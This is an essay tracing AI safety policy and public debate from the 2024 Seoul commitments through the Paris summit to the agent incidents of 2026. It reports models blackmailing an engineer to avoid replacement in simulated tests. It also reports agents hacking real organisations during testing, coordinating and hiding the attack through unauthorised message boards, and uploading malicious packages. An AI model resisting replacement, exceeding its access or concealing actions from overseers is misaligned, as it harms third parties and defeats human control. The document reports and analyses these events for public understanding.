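In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would define the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would test for those risks and keep them below the thresholds. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "in the extreme" not develop or release the model at all. The companies also agreed to assign staff and resources to this work and to be open about their progress. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them, and each company set its own thresholds.

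METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared the published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The table, based on its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), shows where the sixteen original signatories stood. The last column lists the risks in each framework that are closest to loss of control. "Deceptive alignment" means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

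| Company | Framework by March 2025 | Conditions for halting development | Risks closest to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | Autonomous AI research |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | Models copying themselves; AI research |
| Google | Published | Yes | Deceptive alignment; AI research |
| Microsoft | Published | Yes | Advanced autonomy |
| Meta | Published | Yes | None |
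| G42 | Published | Yes | None |
| Amazon | Published | No | Automated AI research |
| Naver | Published | No | Loss of control |
| xAI | Draft | No | Loss of control |
| Cohere | Published | No | None |
| IBM, Samsung | Similar documents | — | — |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | None | — | — |

Ten of the sixteen companies had published what METR counted as a framework, but only six had written down conditions for halting development. Naver and xAI, the two companies that listed loss of control by name, were not among the six. xAI acknowledged in its draft that its plans for loss of control were incomplete.

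The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged the companies more strictly because it checked every part of the commitments. It found that six companies had fully met them by the deadline, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten that had not fully met them. It gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and found the thresholds vague at every company.

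In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). The review was not neutral, because the institute campaigns for tougher action and several of the reviewers share its concerns. If Cowen meant that safety work would disappear from the companies, he was wrong, but the commitments did not show that safety work had much influence over them.

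### SB 1047 and the end of Biden's order

Unlike the Seoul commitments, California's SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on AI developers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a powerful model that carried an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". They would also have had to pass annual audits and certify their compliance to a new state body, under penalty of perjury (Fortune, 2024).

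Opponents in industry, universities and Washington argued that the bill was vague and would stifle innovation. Pirate Wires (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener a 14-page letter. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, calling for workable, evidence-based regulation. Martin Casado (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, described the relief among fellow opponents but added that hundreds of other AI bills were still moving through state legislatures.

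Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's executive order, which had required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. Congress had passed nothing to replace it. Mowshowitz pointed out in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that without the order or SB 1047, governments lacked the basic information to check whether companies were keeping their voluntary promises.

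### The Paris summit

France renamed the third summit the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than Bletchley, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron used it to raise money, announcing €109 billion of investment in AI in France. He advertised the country's nuclear power to builders of data centres with the slogan "plug baby, plug". Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission announced €200 billion for AI in Europe. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford welcomed the French investment but noted that it was unclear how, and over how many years, the money would be spent.

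Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the Paris summit, described it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that the organisers gave little room to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio's team had just finished. Discussion of the report took place in a back room, he said, and participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. He also reported that delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Some of the roughly 100 side events focused on loss of human control, and Bengio spoke at many of them.

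The Bletchley and Paris declarations differ most clearly on control. At Bletchley, governments had listed problems of control among AI's substantial risks. The Paris statement, signed by 61 countries and regional blocs, left this concern out and covered access to AI in poorer countries, jobs, energy use and conditions for innovation. Its few concrete measures included a public-interest AI platform and observatories to study AI's effects on work.

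Vice-President JD Vance told the leaders that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but to discuss opportunity. He said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He argued that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry, attacked the EU's digital laws and warned against ideological bias in AI. He also suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, as some critics of the 2023 warnings had suspected. Wildeford replied that the largest technology companies were mostly lobbying against regulation.

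China signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused. American negotiators had reportedly insisted that it leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. They still objected to the final text, apparently because it emphasized multilateral cooperation and referred to diversity, inclusion and the environment. The British government's spokesman said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security".

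Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are forms of misuse. But Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, still warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The United States renamed its institute a few months later, replacing "safety" with "standards and innovation".

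### Explaining the vibe shift

Commentators called the change of tone a "vibe shift". They disagree about its cause, partly because they are explaining the behaviour of different groups. There is little evidence that many people who feared losing control of AI in 2023 had changed their minds. Elections had changed the leaders of two of the leading governments, and Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden, who had taken up the subject in 2023, were both out of office by the time of the Paris summit.

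Axios thought that users had become familiar with AI, and that the doomers' scenarios looked more far-fetched as people met "the limits and frustrations" of the tools they could use and no catastrophe happened. The fall in YouGov's and Gallup's figures between 2023 and early 2025 is consistent with this. But frustration explains the mood of May 2024 better than that of February 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that in the three months before the Paris summit, models had made astonishing progress on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning that were designed to be difficult. If disappointment with AI had been the main cause, this progress should have made governments more worried.

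Others emphasise money. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites the French AI company Mistral. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, though it had proposed such rules itself 18 months earlier. Mistral had raised €105 million in between. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and Macron's former minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act could kill the company. Investors with money at stake also led the campaign against SB 1047 in California, which Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, called a "winning crusade". These cases show that companies had influence, but not that lobbying changed anyone's view of the danger. Growing sales probably made the companies' case easier to accept.

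The safety movement also had money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *2024* put the total from effective altruism at $1.6 billion and argued that campaigners had brought the backlash on themselves by going too far. One proposal called for a 20-year pause, and another would have banned the open release of models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, a limit that Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. Weiss-Blatt treated SB 1047 as the clearest case, because its liability rules united academics and start-ups against it. She also quoted Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, who came to think that the law might have set the bar too high.

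Some people inside the movement partly agreed. People interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) disagreed about what mistakes the movement had made, but one of the most common answers was that it had relied too much on theoretical arguments. Overreach probably helps explain the veto, but it explains less about Paris, where nobody was proposing a ban and the organisers left out even the cautious wording that France had accepted at Bletchley.

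International rivalry explains that better. In *The Paris Summit*, written for the European Policy Centre, Torchio (2025) blames the race between the United States and China for the move away from safety. CSIS likewise saw AI changing from a reason for countries to cooperate into a source of competition between them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused record losses in the shares of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and a prominent Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". European governments feared falling behind both countries. Ministers could accept that AI was dangerous and still speed it up because they thought it worse to let someone else get there first. Kraus considers the Trump administration the chief cause of the wider retreat, but notes that France had changed course before Trump's election. A Democratic governor had also vetoed SB 1047 before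 the election.

In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the fear of losing control of AI was never well founded. In his account, officials in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse what he regards as science fiction but afraid to dismiss it. They adopted the vague term "AI safety" to satisfy the doomers while working on real problems, such as biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks, and Paris gave them a chance to drop the pretence. MacCarthy still wants government institutes to test models for those dangers. His account fits Britain's explanation of the new name, but not Kyle's warning about losing control. Even if he is right about the risk, that doesn't explain why governments waited until 2025 to change course, since the arguments against the fear were available in 2023.

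### Those who thought the retreat a mistake

MacCarthy and Wildeford both thought that American and British signatures in Paris would have confirmed that existential risk no longer mattered. MacCarthy therefore regretted that the two countries had refused to sign, while Wildeford was glad. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Mowshowitz described it as coordination against AI safety and concluded that there was no longer any hope of international agreement through these summits.

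Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He wanted a separate process for the most advanced models, rather than an attempt to return to Bletchley's aims at the next summit, in India. He thought a summit that combined extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak agreements on all of them. A separate process would also require less regulation across the economy, so the Trump administration might find it easier to accept. He also thought a major security incident involving a powerful model could bring the risks back to public attention.

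Wildeford doubted that the new mood would last. He wrote that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022, and that people tend to overcorrect after a sharp change, as they did when they first dismissed COVID and then expected it to transform society permanently. He predicted that the consensus would be quite different again in 2026, and AI agents began to shift it before the end of 2025.

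## 2025 and after: AI agents revive the concern

In 2023 most people knew AI as a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves a person to decide what to do with the answer. An agent acts on its own answers. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the basic design, in which an ordinary computer program sends a language model the goal and the current state of the task, asks what to do next, carries out the suggestion and asks again.

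Over hundreds of such steps, an agent can do something nobody asked for. Researchers could therefore test for the beginnings of loss of control by giving an agent a job and checking whether it broke a rule or hid what it had done. Before that, both sides had mostly argued about systems that did not exist yet.

### Longer tasks

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, followed in February. By September 2026, millions of developers were using coding agents every day, according to Newport.

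METR, the nonprofit that had compared the companies' safety frameworks, measured how fast these systems were improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent works. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, puts the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues put that of o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. If horizons kept growing at the same rate, agents would become able to do a month's software work sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

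People can't rely on an agent that succeeds only half the time. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were four to six times shorter, which would be roughly 20 to 30 minutes for o3. Agents also did worse at messy tasks, where they got little feedback or had to look for information. The measurements became less precise as models improved. Understanding AI reported that METR's range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was 5 to 66 hours. By May of that year, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing set of tasks. Still, the horizons were clearly getting longer, and longer tasks usually involve more steps that nobody checks.

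### The warnings of 2025

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In it, companies use AI to speed up AI research until they have built systems far more capable than people, and in one of the two endings those systems wipe out humanity. Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI and had a good record as a forecaster. *AI 2027* predicted "stumbling agents" for mid-2025, which fairly described the error-prone products then on sale.

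In May, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail an engineer in a simulated test to avoid being replaced. In June, the company reported that models from other developers did the same at rates of up to 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

An obvious objection is that the researchers staged these scenes. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description, which shows that its staff supplied the emails revealing the planned replacement and the engineer's extramarital affair. Because the scene made blackmail so easy, a high rate of it there is poor evidence of how often an agent would try it at work. But the tests did show that models from several companies could take harmful actions that nobody had requested.

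Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk for over two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September. The "it" is superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities. In October the Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, as did Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump.

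### The GPT-5 disappointment

Despite these warnings, concern did not revive steadily. In August, The Atlantic's introduction to Wong's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) called the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss". By December, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an MIT Technology Review article, described the same people as on the defensive.

One reason was talk of a financial bubble in AI. Another was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. Sam Altman had compared it to an expert with a PhD in every subject, but users ran into bugs, and OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models before reversing the decision. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the doomers had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can.

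GPT-5 fell short of its advertising but was still an advance. It had some of the best benchmark scores of any model, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, longer than o3's. The disappointment is better evidence of how high expectations had risen than of a halt in progress.

The MIT Technology Review article draws on interviews with 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it. Most now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought a year earlier, and some were relieved, but they remained just as committed. Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, argued many people should be working on AGI even if it were 30 years away. The interviewees worried more about politics. California had passed SB 53, which the article calls the first major American AI safety bill, but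 Kokotajlo thought policy was getting worse overall.

### AI as normal technology

The main rival to Kokotajlo's view came from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, appeared in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They expect AI to follow the same course because businesses and institutions are slow to adopt new methods and reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, to be an incoherent idea.

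They also argue that harsh measures to prevent a takeover would do damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb unpredictable shocks.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that disappointment with GPT-5 was a bad reason to adopt their view, because their argument did not depend on slow technical progress. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. They pointed out that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology had been "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its social effects had mostly been wrong, as he accepted.

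### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing internally. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into other organisations, also during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, and four according to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

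In late August METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate, published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face case. Futrelle writes that some 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and then tried to cover it up, using message boards they had set up without permission. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure people would get another warning this clear before it was too late.

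The attack did not meet the definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues used that year, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It comes closer to the lower threshold in the European Union's code of practice, which does not depend on how hard control is to regain. The attack also weakened the objection to the 2025 tests, because its targets were real organisations.

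### The resignation and the call to slow down

The largest surge of public attention came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th. In a post that reached 100 million people, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

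The Associated Press report carried by ABC News refers to "two former Anthropic safety researchers" who had aired such concerns. That description does not fit Coxon, who said in his post, quoted in Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), that he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The distinction matters because people expect safety researchers to worry about safety, whereas Coxon had helped make the models more capable. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) names two other people who left that week for independent safety research, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic.

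On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman and Elon Musk also urged a slowdown that week. In 2023 Altman and Amodei had signed the statement on extinction but not the letter in favour of a pause.

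Washington was divided. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Later that month, Trump told the United Nations that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win overall, according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026) by Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press. Sinha also pointed out that safety fears had taken over the public debate at least once a year since the pause letter.

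### Why the fear returned

David Futrelle, writing in The Nation, thought events had proved the risk. He compared the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one can expect many more, and listed further attacks. OpenAI had admitted that its agents also hacked a German wiki and reached RubyGems, a store of code that much of the software industry uses. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

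The disclosures are strong evidence that agents can cause harm nobody intended, and in large numbers. They are weaker evidence about extinction because, as Futrelle acknowledges, the agents in the Hugging Face attack did not show superhuman intelligence. The disclosures also don't fully explain the timing of the reaction, since the biggest reaction followed a resignation, weeks after the first break-ins became public.

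Newport blamed how companies had built these agents. Developers had given them hacking tools and removed the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The agents ran for days with few checks on what they could do and no human supervision. He argued that ordinary coding agents were different, and OpenAI had found no severe incidents in tens of millions of records of their work. He wanted companies to stop developing the dangerous kind, which he thought would cost them almost no revenue. He doubted that agents built on language models could become superintelligent by themselves, but he expected them to do serious damage anyway.

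This explains the break-ins well, and the Associated Press also noted that people had disabled some guardrails, but it is less reassuring about the future. Bengio and colleagues had already listed access among the conditions for loss of control, and people decide how much access an agent gets. Developers often switch safeguards off in tests to see what a model can do, and customers want agents that can work longer without supervision. Newport's remedy would require competing companies to hold back together, as Amodei also asked.

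One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased, which is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment. But they had also argued for limits outside the AI system itself, and stronger ones might have stopped the attack. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine its effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. In their view, AI is advancing much faster on problems with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In one of their studies, expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers produced by frontier agents.

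Other critics thought, as some had in 2023, that the industry was selling a story. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had caused such alarm by repeating old claims. He thought years of hearing about brilliant men and their uncontrollable inventions had prepared the public to believe such claims, and that journalists rarely asked why the people making them counted as experts on extinction. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presents the warnings as a way to make the industry's work seem important enough to justify enormous investment.

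In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) argued that talk of extinction let companies avoid discussing harms that people could already see. She set aside whether tech executives were sincere, but found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

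The commercial explanation fits the executives better than the employees. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had reason to make their technology seem powerful. But AI stocks fell during the September alarm, and a senior researcher's admission that his company had no plan for superintelligence seems unlikely to attract investors. Coxon had given up his job and denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. Ball suggests that the industry has come to believe its own myth, in which case its warnings are sincere but could still be wrong.

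Some people thought the alarm was about the wrong danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expected people to use AI against one another and thought any system powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. The second claim is doubtful, since intelligent people do not always value the lives of others. In that month's Quinnipiac poll, concern about misuse was more common than concern about autonomous agents.

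### Governments after the warnings

Several governments returned to the subject in November, but the Trump administration remained unconvinced. On the 9th, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Emmanuel Macron, who had used the 2025 Paris summit to attract investment, now asked for outside tests of AI models and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised the tests only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

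Britain used stronger language. In a statement on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI, and warned that systems might soon begin to improve themselves without human direction. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law in September, but according to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.
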